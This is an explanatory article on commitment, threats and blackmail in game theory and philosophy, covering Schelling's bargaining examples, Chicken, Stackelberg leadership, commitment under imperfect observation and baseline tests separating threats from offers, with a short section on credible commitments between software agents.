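# Commitment, threats and trade between strategic agents

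## The games and ideas needed to follow the subject

In game theory and the philosophy of rational choice, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future conduct. The agent may be a person, firm, state or computer program. A commitment may be unconditional ("I will do A") or conditional ("I will do A if you do B"). An offer is a conditional commitment to benefit someone who complies, and a threat is a conditional commitment to harm someone who does not. An agent that binds itself can change what others do, which is why economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied commitments since the 1950s. AI researchers began studying them more recently.

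An agent can be better off with fewer options, even though it could always leave the extra ones unused. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, and so has little reason to believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. The man then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale will accept $16,000. By making every higher price worse for the buyer, the bet saves him up to $4,000.

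The trick works only if the seller thinks ahead. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows why. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death by falling rock, and one carries a 20% chance of a cobra bite. An extra bridge can never hurt this traveller, because the danger on each bridge doesn't depend on which others are open. But if a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, waiting wherever she expects the traveller to cross, each bridge matters both as a route and as something the pursuer takes into account. An option can be a liability once other people are reasoning about an agent's options, but it isn't always one. If the traveller blew up two of the bridges, the pursuer would know to wait at the third.

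### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists call any situation like the pursuer's a game. To describe one, they list the players, the strategies open to each player, and each player's payoff in each outcome. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player might face. A payoff is a number for how much the player wants an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. Someone who enjoys revenge therefore has different payoffs from someone who does not, and is playing a different game.

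A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for using equilibria as predictions. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, and the prediction would fail. This argument rules out predictions that are not equilibria, but it gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another when a game has several. An equilibrium can also be bad for every player. To compare outcomes, economists use Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one player better off and no player worse off.

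### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the row player one more point in both cases, and the same is true for the column player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 2, which is a Pareto improvement, but neither player can bring it about alone.

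Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who speed towards each other. Each may swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here the best response depends on what the other driver does. Going straight yields 4 rather than 3 if the other driver swerves, but swerving yields 2 rather than 0 if the other driver goes straight. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and a third in which both choose at random, swerving with probability 2/3. Swerving against an opponent who randomizes this way yields 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3 on average, and going straight yields 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so neither choice is better. The drivers crash one time in nine in this third equilibrium.

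Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses two measures that show how the games differ. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what a player gains by defecting against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both equal 1. In Chicken, where going straight counts as defecting, greed is again 1 but fear is −2, so a driver does better to swerve if the other is set on going straight. This is why commitment works in Chicken. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other gets 2 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves and the first driver gets 4. Committing to an action gains a player nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player defects whatever that action is.

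The payoffs in Chicken also add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash. The players are competing over shares of that total, but the result is disastrous for both if neither gives way. In Schelling's example, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. The payoffs alone do not determine which truck backs up. Myerson stresses another of Schelling's ideas, the focal point, which is an equilibrium that players may choose because something in custom or history draws their attention to it. An arbitrator whom both rivals accept can award a disputed asset to one of them without police to enforce the ruling, because the loser would rather go without than fight. A player can also settle the matter in their own favour by making a commitment.

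### The threat game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken the players move at the same time, but a threat unfolds in steps. The threatener first decides whether to threaten the target. The target then gives in or refuses, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in | 4 | −4 |
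| The target refuses and the threatener does the harm | −1 | −6 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does not do the harm | 0 | 0 |

A target who gives in loses 4 points to the threatener. Both lose points if the threatener does the harm, and the threatener mentions it only in the hope of getting the 4 points, so this is blackmail in the literature's sense.

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction, starting with the last choice and working back to the first. The threatener chooses last. It gets −1 by doing the harm and 0 by not doing it, so it does not do it. The target can work this out, and it refuses because it would lose 4 by giving in and nothing by refusing. At the start, the threatener therefore expects 0 whether it makes the threat or stays silent. It may or may not make the threat, but the threat does not work.

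Nash equilibrium alone would not have given this answer. Suppose the threatener plans to threaten and to do the harm if the target refuses, and the target plans to give in. The target would get −6 instead of −4 by refusing, and the threatener already has its best payoff in the game, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. They do so only because the threatener never has to do the harm. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be best responses at every point of the game, including points they never reach. The threatener's plan fails this test because doing the harm after a refusal would lower its own payoff.

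People often fail to behave as this solution predicts. Clifton points to the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Backward induction recommends accepting any positive amount, yet people typically turn down unfair splits, which amounts to carrying out a threat at their own expense. Clifton treats this as irrational by the standard of subgame perfection. It could equally show that the experimenters have the payoffs wrong, since someone who gives up money to punish an insulting offer cares about more than money. In either case, the target of a human's threat cannot assume that the person will back down if the target refuses.

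If the threatener binds itself before the target chooses, refusal automatically triggers the harm. The threatener loses the better of its two options after a refusal, which is to do no harm and get 0. The target now gets −4 if it gives in and −6 if it refuses, so it gives in. The threatener gets 4 instead of 0 and avoids the loss it would take from carrying out the harm. Schelling observed that such a threatener does not want to carry out the threat, either before or after the event, but has a reason to bind itself to do so because the threat alone achieves its aim.

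The target can also bind itself, if it moves first. Suppose it has bound itself to refuse, and the threatener knows this. A threatener that binds itself now gets −1, and one that makes an empty threat gets 0, so neither kind of threat gains anything. The target keeps its 0 by giving up the option of surrender. Schelling collected everyday examples, including time locks on bank vaults, trucks with a notice that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was on record, which made it pointless to press them.

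The order in which the agents commit matters a great deal. If the threatener has already committed to its threat, a target that then commits to refusing guarantees itself a loss of 6, when it could have given in and lost 4. If each side commits without knowing whether the other has, the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 6, which neither wanted.

Promises have the same problem as threats. Myerson considers a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players play twice. One player promises to cooperate in round two if the other cooperates in round one. With the payoffs given above, the other player would lose 1 point by cooperating in round one and gain 2 from the promised cooperation in round two, so the deal is attractive. But round two is the last round, and the player who made the promise will do better then by defecting. The other player foresees this, and both defect in both rounds.

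### Where the ideas came from

Schelling, an economist, came to the subject mostly through practical work. His 1956 essay put the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled in 1993 that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding book on game theory, though not from the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work. The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which extended the argument to nuclear deterrence, strikes, price wars and the disciplining of children.

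The book also changed game theory. Myerson writes that in the 1950s most game theorists used models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by acting together, and that assumed away the problem of commitment. Selten pointed this out in 1964, citing Schelling, and published his work on subgame perfection a year later.

At about the same time, another economist, Robert Strotz, came to self-binding by asking whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected happens (Strotz 1955, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*). The person generally won't, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. This means that each further day of delay multiplies a pleasure's value by the same factor *k*, so a pleasure *t* days away has weight *k^t*.

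Suppose someone gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. Doing a chore loses them 6 points that day and gains them 10 the next. A week ahead, the chore is worth −3 + 5 = 2, so they resolve to do it. When the day comes, it is worth −6 + 5 = −1, so they put it off. Strotz described two remedies. Under "consistent planning", people choose only among plans they will actually carry out. Under "precommitment", they remove the later choice or attach a penalty to it. He counted Christmas savings clubs as precommitment, and admitted that he took his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments even though he could have used the interest. He also noted that people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and will give something up to keep their options open.

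Strotz's person and Schelling's bargainer both limit their own future choices, but the first does it to control his own later behavior and the second to influence the other side. A bargainer who binds himself in secret therefore gains nothing, because the other side will act as though he could still retreat. Secrecy doesn't reduce the benefit to a saver who locks money away, since he only has to stop himself.

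### Software agents

Burnt bridges and enforceable bets are clumsy ways to commit, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they will hold. Programs may be able to commit more effectively. Clifton's agenda, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, lists three abilities that advanced AI could change: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building a successor, and modelling other agents. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. A program that can read another's code can look up how it would respond to a threat instead of guessing, and a program that has a copy of the other can run it to see the response. An agent that can rewrite itself may also be able to delete its option of backing down, which is the change that raised the threatener's payoff from 0 to 4.

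Even so, AI commitments are not credible by default. Clifton notes that AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, and that a system whose workings are hard to interpret will have trouble proving what it will do. More openness could either hinder commitments or encourage them. Close monitoring may expose a doomsday device before its builder finishes it, but a driver in a game of Chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Clifton also lists research on commitment as a possible hazard, since a better understanding of it might make threats more effective.

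The 2025 paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reviews theory on agents that read or simulate one another's programs. It includes a result by Kovarik and colleagues that simulation can produce cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate their own contracts in a game that combines bargaining with navigation towards a goal. They found that the contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

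## Commitment: what it is and when it pays

An agent can commit itself by removing one of its future options, or by attaching a penalty to that option large enough to change its choice.

A commitment that is too weak can be worse than none. Schelling's house buyer values the house at $20,000. If he had bet only $1,000 that he would pay no more than $16,000, the seller could ask for $18,900, and the buyer would pay it, lose the bet and still come out $100 ahead. He needs to stake at least $4,000 before he will refuse every price above $16,000. In the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a commitment with too small a penalty as merely a loss that the player would impose on himself.

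### Commitments and mere statements

Before a game of Chicken, a driver may privately decide to go straight. This is an intention, and he can drop it without penalty when the other car gets close. A friend who knows him may predict that he will go straight, but the prediction has no effect on what he does. If his brakes have failed and he tells the other driver so, he is giving a warning, because he is reporting a fact that would keep him going straight whether or not he mentioned it. He may also announce that he will go straight. Economists call an announcement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. If he throws the steering wheel out of the window, he makes a commitment, because he has removed his own ability to swerve.

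Cheap talk sometimes works. If two friends want to spend the evening together and one says "the opera", both now have a reason to go there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bare promise to cooperate is useless because the speaker does better by defecting whatever the listener believes. In Chicken, a driver's announcement that he won't swerve is little better. He wants the other driver to swerve even if he secretly plans to swerve himself, so he would say the same thing either way, and the other driver learns nothing from it. Words can still become a commitment if the speaker would lose enough by breaking them, for instance because he has staked his reputation on them.

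### Response rules

An unconditional commitment fixes an action, while a response rule fixes how an agent will react to each thing the other party might do. A response rule can succeed where every unconditional commitment fails, as one of Schelling's games shows. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

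Column does better with X whether Row plays A or B, so Row gets 2 by committing to A and 1 by committing to B. Committing to a random choice between them doesn't help, because Column still plays X. If Row instead commits to answering Y with A and X with B, Column gets 4 from Y and 1 from X, so it plays Y and Row gets 4.

Row needs both halves of the rule. If it bound itself only to answer X with B, it could still answer Y with B, which gives it 5 instead of 4. Column would foresee getting 0 from Y and choose X, which gives it 1. Schelling concluded that threats and promises are best treated as aspects of a single tactic, which he called "selective and conditional self-commitment". The timing also differs from that of an unconditional commitment, because Row must fix its rule before Column moves but act after Column does.

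### Leaders and followers

The standard model of unconditional commitment is the Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed two firms deciding how much to produce. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, observes it and chooses a best response. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) used the following example, with the leader's payoff first.

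| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the two move at the same time, the leader plays U, which gives it one point more than D whatever the follower plays. The follower expects this and plays L, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to D, the follower's best response is R and the leader gets 3. Committing to the worse action helps the leader because it changes what the follower plays.

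The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which means choosing its action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it commits to playing U with probability *p*. The follower's expected payoff is *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so it is willing to play R if *p* is at most 1/2. While the follower plays R, the leader's average payoff is 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. The best commitment is therefore an even mix, which gives the leader 3.5. The follower gets only 0.5, compared with 1 in the other two cases.

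When the leader plays U exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 3.5 only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The tie-break makes little difference, because if the leader plays U 49% of the time instead, the follower strictly prefers R and the leader gets 3.49.

The follower must also know the probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. If it saw the outcome, it would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average only 2.5. The leader must be bound to play whatever the draw selects. Once the follower has chosen R, the leader would get 4 by playing U, so it has a reason to switch to U whenever the draw selects D, which happens half the time. The model assumes that it plays D anyway.

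Leading in this way is rarely a disadvantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, studied two-player games in which the leader may commit to a mixed strategy. They found that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the same player's payoffs in simultaneous play, both in Nash equilibrium and in correlated equilibrium, where the players follow recommendations from a shared random signal. The comparison is between ranges because ties can leave several payoffs possible. The basic reason for the result is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to it.

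The result depends on allowing mixed strategies. Suppose the traveller from the bridge example has two equally safe bridges, and the pursuer can watch only one. She gets across half the time by choosing at random. If she had to commit openly to one bridge, the pursuer would always be there, but she could commit openly to tossing a coin and still get across half the time.

A leader may also be able to commit to paying the follower. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, extended the model to payments that depend on the outcome. These can help even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where committing to an action gains nothing. With the payoffs given earlier, if the leader commits to defect and to pay the follower slightly more than 1 point for cooperating, the follower does better by cooperating than by defecting,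 which would give it 1. The leader gets 3 points from defecting against a cooperator and keeps almost 2 after the payment, compared with 1 from mutual defection.

### When the follower might misread the leader

All of this assumes that the follower sees the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically.

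| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In simultaneous play, both players choose C and the leader gets 4. A leader who visibly commits to S gets 5, because the follower's best response to S is S.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, which is right 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to C, so this is not an equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain that the leader plays C, it will ignore a signal of S and play C, and the leader's best response is C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomizing), and it gives the leader 4, the same as if it had not moved first. A more accurate signal does not help, because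 as long as an error is possible, a follower who is already certain of the leader's move has no reason to act on the signal.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In this equilibrium, if the signal is 99% accurate, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower plays S after an S signal, but after a C signal it plays S about 49% of the time and C about 51%. A C signal is as likely to come from a misread S as from a real C, so the follower is indifferent between S and C and willing to randomize. It plays C just often enough to remove the leader's gain from switching to C.

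The leader averages 4.99 in this equilibrium and would average about 4.88 with a 90% accurate signal. Turocy found that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate, and at that threshold the leader still gets 4.5.

The reply does not rule out Bagwell's equilibrium, or a third one in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium favourable to the leader. But a sceptic can point out that a leader who is indifferent between S and C has no positive reason to choose S exactly 99% of the time.

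The favourable outcome would be easier to believe if the leader sometimes made mistakes. Suppose a leader aiming for either action takes the other one 5% of the time, while the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower expects the leader to aim for S and the signal shows C, a mistake by the leader is about five times as likely as a wrong signal, so the follower should act on the signal. The leader then does best to aim for S, and neither player has to randomize on purpose. Bagwell's equilibrium is also no longer an equilibrium, because a follower who expected C would respond to a signal of S by playing S.

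Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute with economics students in Berlin. Leaders earned 4.80 marks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. In the noisy versions, the leader sealed a choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the leader's actual choice or the other one on the outside of the envelope. Each of the three main sessions had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who met a new partner every round.

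| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing S in round 1 | Leaders choosing S in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The 10% noise made leaders less likely to choose S at first, but they returned to it with experience. In an extra session with the same noise and ten rounds, the number choosing S rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual move, and leaders learned to rely on this. Across the noisy sessions, followers who saw the signal S responded with C in only 16 of 212 cases.

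This is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players, at least in a game this small. It is weaker evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, because followers saw the signal C so rarely that the experiment could hardly test how they would respond to it. The students may just have taken signals at face value. Oddly, leaders used their advantage less when followers saw their moves perfectly than when the signal had 1% noise. Huck and Müller suspected that the students playing without noise were bored.

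The mixed-strategy result extends to many other games, but not to all. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, setting aside games with coincidental ties in the payoffs, small noise approximately preserves at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* identifies a class of games in which this fails. In these games, the payoff from a commitment depends on prices that other agents choose from a continuous range.

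A similar problem arises if the follower can see perfectly but has to pay to look. A follower who is sure what it will see won't pay, and a leader whom nobody is watching has no reason to keep to S. In many standard games, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of looking leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move at all. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, which fits the Berlin results.

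Bagwell's small game again has a mixed equilibrium that favours the leader. If looking at the leader's move lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1, the leader can play S 90% of the time while the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S. The leader's average payoff is then 5. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy.

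### When it is better to wait

A player who commits early gives up the chance to use what it learns later. Suppose Schelling's buyer thinks the seller's minimum price is equally likely to be $15,000 or $17,000, and that without a bet they would settle halfway between that minimum and $20,000. The buyer would then pay $17,500 or $18,500, and gain $2,000 on average. If he bets that he will pay no more than $16,000, he gains $4,000 from a seller with the lower minimum and nothing from one with the higher minimum, who won't sell. That is also $2,000 on average, so the bet doesn't improve his average gain. If the higher minimum is more likely, the bet lowers it.

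If the buyer can find out the seller's minimum before he bets, he can set his limit just above it and gain almost $5,000 or almost $3,000, depending on the minimum. Waiting for the information doubles his average gain to nearly $4,000, but the seller may use the delay to make a commitment of his own.

In other games a player does better as the follower, even if the only thing it can learn by waiting is the other player's move. Suppose two firms have no production costs. In one market they choose quantities, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. In another they choose prices, and the number of units each firm sells is 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. The table gives their profits.

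| The firms choose | Each firm, moving together | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Prices | 16 | 18 | 25 |

In the first market, the leader raises its output from 4 to 6, and the follower cuts its own from 4 to 3 to keep the price from falling further. In the second, the leader raises its price from 4 to 6. The follower raises its price too, but only to 5, and so takes customers from the leader. In both markets, a firm does better by leading than by moving at the same time as its rival, as von Stengel and Zamir's result would suggest, but in the second it does better still by following.

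Economists call the firms' choices strategic complements when an increase in one firm's action leads the other to increase its own, as with these prices. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 14* (2010) advise a player in this position to make the other side move first. Schelling had noticed this in industries with a few large sellers, where price leadership may be an unprofitable role that small firms avoid and the largest has to accept.

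If the roles of leader and follower aren't assigned, each player must decide whether to lead. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, modelled this as a choice between committing early, so that the opponent has to respond, and waiting to respond to the opponent. Both players may commit early. If both firms in the quantity market above commit to the leader's output of 6, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing.

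This risk can differ between firms. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, studied a market in which two firms choose quantities and one has higher costs, and found that committing is riskier for the high-cost firm. They then applied risk dominance, a criterion that favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the other will do. Under this criterion, the low-cost firm commits and the high-cost firm waits.

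## Offers, threats and blackmail: where the lines fall

A threat differs from an offer in that the speaker commits to a harm instead of a benefit. Writers on decision theory use "blackmail" and "extortion" for a threat to do something that would leave the threatener worse off, made only because the target may give in. Lawyers and most other people use "blackmail" more narrowly, for demanding money to keep a secret.

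*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a clear case of extortion. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money. Pressing it would cost her $500, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. Other cases are harder to classify, because "harm" and "benefit" are relative to a baseline and people disagree about which baseline to use.

### Threats, promises, warnings and assurances

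Schelling reserved the word "threat" for a statement that the speaker will do something he would rather not do when the time comes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is warning him, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning can help both sides by steering the listener away from an outcome neither wants. Alice would be warning Bob if pressing the button earned her $500 instead of costing her $500.

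Schelling preferred to define a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. This is why the law counts being open to lawsuits among a company's privileges. Nobody would lend to a company they could not sue. People without such a mechanism may badly want to make a promise and be unable to. For example, a kidnapper may wish to free his prisoner, who would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can make the oath binding. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, so that the kidnapper could rely on his silence.

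Threats also need an assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that the speaker won't shoot if the listener stops. This assurance is fairly easy to give when the threat is meant to deter, because every day without a shot confirms it. It is harder to give when the threat is meant to make someone act, which Schelling called compellence, because someone who retreats a mile cannot be sure that the enemy won't demand a second. Blackmailers have the same difficulty, because after Bob pays $1,000, he still has $9,000 that the button could destroy.

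Someone who makes a promise also has to give something up when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat does so only when it fails. To get the $1,000 by a promise, Alice would have to give Bob something he values at more than $1,000, and the deal would benefit her only if that thing cost her less than $1,000. A threat needs no such gain from trade, because if it works, she never presses the button and gives up nothing for the money. Promising too much therefore wastes money, while Alice may lose no more by making an oversized threat than a small one.

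The risk that a threat will fail gives the threatener some reason for restraint. Suppose Alice's message has a one-in-five chance of never reaching Bob. If she has bound herself to press the button unless he pays, she averages 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $500 = $700. If she binds herself to press it with only 15% probability, Bob still expects to lose $1,500 by refusing, so he pays if he gets the message, and she averages $785. Schelling analysed such fractional threats and found that the threatener does best with the lowest probability that still makes the target give in.

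### The baseline test

The same words can make a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* observes that a robber might say "your money or your life", but so might a company that sells a life-saving drug. Most philosophers who try to separate the two start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which compares the proposal with a baseline. In the encyclopedia's version of the test, the proposer says what it will do if the target complies and what it will do if the target refuses. The proposal is a threat if the one the target likes less would leave the target worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Otherwise it is an offer. People can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent who doesn't provide a holiday to people who don't pay leaves them where they would normally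 be, so the agent is making an offer.

"Expected" can refer to what people predict or to what morality requires. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought it was a threat, but he didn't always favour the moral baseline. He also imagined a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 a dose and now demands an unpleasant task as well. Zimmerman (1981) supposes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that the supplier morally ought to provide no drug at all, yet Nozick considered this proposal a threat too. His rule was to use whichever baseline the target prefers, which is the moral one for the slave and the usual one for the addict.

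Zimmerman objected to giving morality this role. If a starving worker's low wage is coercive only when the worker has a right to something better, people must decide whether capitalism is just before they can decide whether the wage is coercive. He argued that by then nobody would care whether the wage was coercive.

Harry Frankfurt also objected to using the usual course of events as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than usual, but he is only making them a worse offer, not threatening them. According to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt preferred to ask what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened.

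*Coercive Offers* sets out the inequalities that the philosopher Hillel Steiner used to define the possibilities, with a similar baseline. Let *a* be how much the target values complying, *b* how much it values refusing, and *n* how much it values what would have happened without the proposal.

- In an offer, *a* > *b* = *n*.
- In a threat, *n* > *a* > *b*.
- In a "throffer", which mixes the two, *a* > *n* > *b*.

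For Bob, *n* is $10,000, *a* is $9,000 and *b* is zero, so he faces a threat. *Coercive Offers* objects that *b* can be greater than *a* in a genuine offer. For example, a very low bid for a house is still an offer, even if the owner would rather refuse it.

### Tests based on motive and communication

Decision theorists often use a counterfactual test instead, asking whether the proposer would still do the harmful act if it knew that the target would never respond. By this test Alice is blackmailing Bob, because pressing the button costs her $500 and she would not press it if she knew he would never pay. If pressing it earned her $500, she would press it even if she knew he would never pay, and an agreement to stop her for $1,000 would leave both of them better off than if she went ahead.

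Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* states the conditions for extortion more fully. The threatener's best outcome must be the target's surrender, and the target must prefer the default, in which nobody makes a threat, to surrendering. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than either backing down or the default. It must also be worse for the target than the default. This last condition separates extortion from ordinary haggling, in which each side hints that it will walk away, because a seller who walks away leaves the buyer where he started. Armstrong's definition therefore includes a motive like the one in the counterfactual test, but it still needs a baseline.

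Whether an announcement is a threat depends on the speaker's motive for the act, which may differ from his motive for announcing it. Nozick discussed an employer who says he will close the business if the workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same course, classifies this as a threat if the employer would rather stay open, and as a warning if he would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to inform the workers. The hard case is an employer who would really close but announces it to influence the vote. Nozick's approach makes this a warning, because the employer isn't closing to penalize the vote, but critics can reply that he is using the announcement just as a threatener would. The counterfactual test also makes it a warning, but gives no answer for an employer who doesn't care whether he stays open. Nozick's approach makes that employer's announcement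 a threat if its purpose is to deter.

A further test for a threat is whether the target would prefer that the other party couldn't reach it. This draws on Schelling's observation that someone who can only lose from a threat has an interest in making communication impossible. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone he can't find, and Schelling half-seriously suggested locking up a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that nobody could receive the ransom demand. By contrast, people don't usually want to avoid hearing a good offer or a useful warning.

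The test works only if one asks what the target would have preferred before the threatener committed. Until Alice commits herself, Bob would like his phone to be dead, because she would then have no reason to threaten him. But if she has already bound herself to press the button unless he pays, he needs to get the message.

### Strikes, boycotts and punishment

Workers whose contract has expired say they will strike unless their pay goes up. Compared with the normal course of events, this is a threat, because the employer normally has a workforce and a strike would leave him worse off. By the moral baseline, it is an offer to work for a higher wage if the workers are free to stop work, since the employer then has no right to their labour. The counterfactual test depends on their alternatives. If they would keep working rather than lose their wages for no gain, they are making a threat, but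 if better jobs are waiting for them elsewhere, they are giving a warning. An employer would usually prefer that the union had no way to present its demand, which also suggests a threat.

People can disagree even about what the usual course of events is. Armstrong imagines a dispute in which management wants to cut pay. The union says the company has always paid decently. Management replies that the company has always made a profit, and that lower pay is normal in a declining industry.

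A boycott has much the same structure as a strike. Customers owe a shop nothing, but it may have come to depend on them. Zimmerman borrows a similar case from Daniel Lyons, in which a long-standing donor tells a college that he will stop giving unless it admits more women. Zimmerman considers this a coercive threat even though the donor owes the college nothing and his demand is just. Armstrong likewise says that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts could count as extortion, depending on the default. He doesn't mean this as a criticism, since people can extort fair treatment. The counterfactual test can also give different results for customers in the same boycott, because some would return if they knew that the shop would never change its policy and others would stay away on principle.

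Most people regard law enforcement as a standard example of coercion, but a state's warning that it will imprison thieves may not count as a threat under either baseline. In a country that has long punished theft, a thief who gets caught goes to prison in the normal course of events, so the warning is not a threat under the usual baseline. It is one only if the comparison is with a country that has no such law. Under the moral baseline, it is not a threat if thieves deserve prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral accounts such as Alan Wertheimer's tend to treat coercion as wrong, which makes justified coercion hard to explain.

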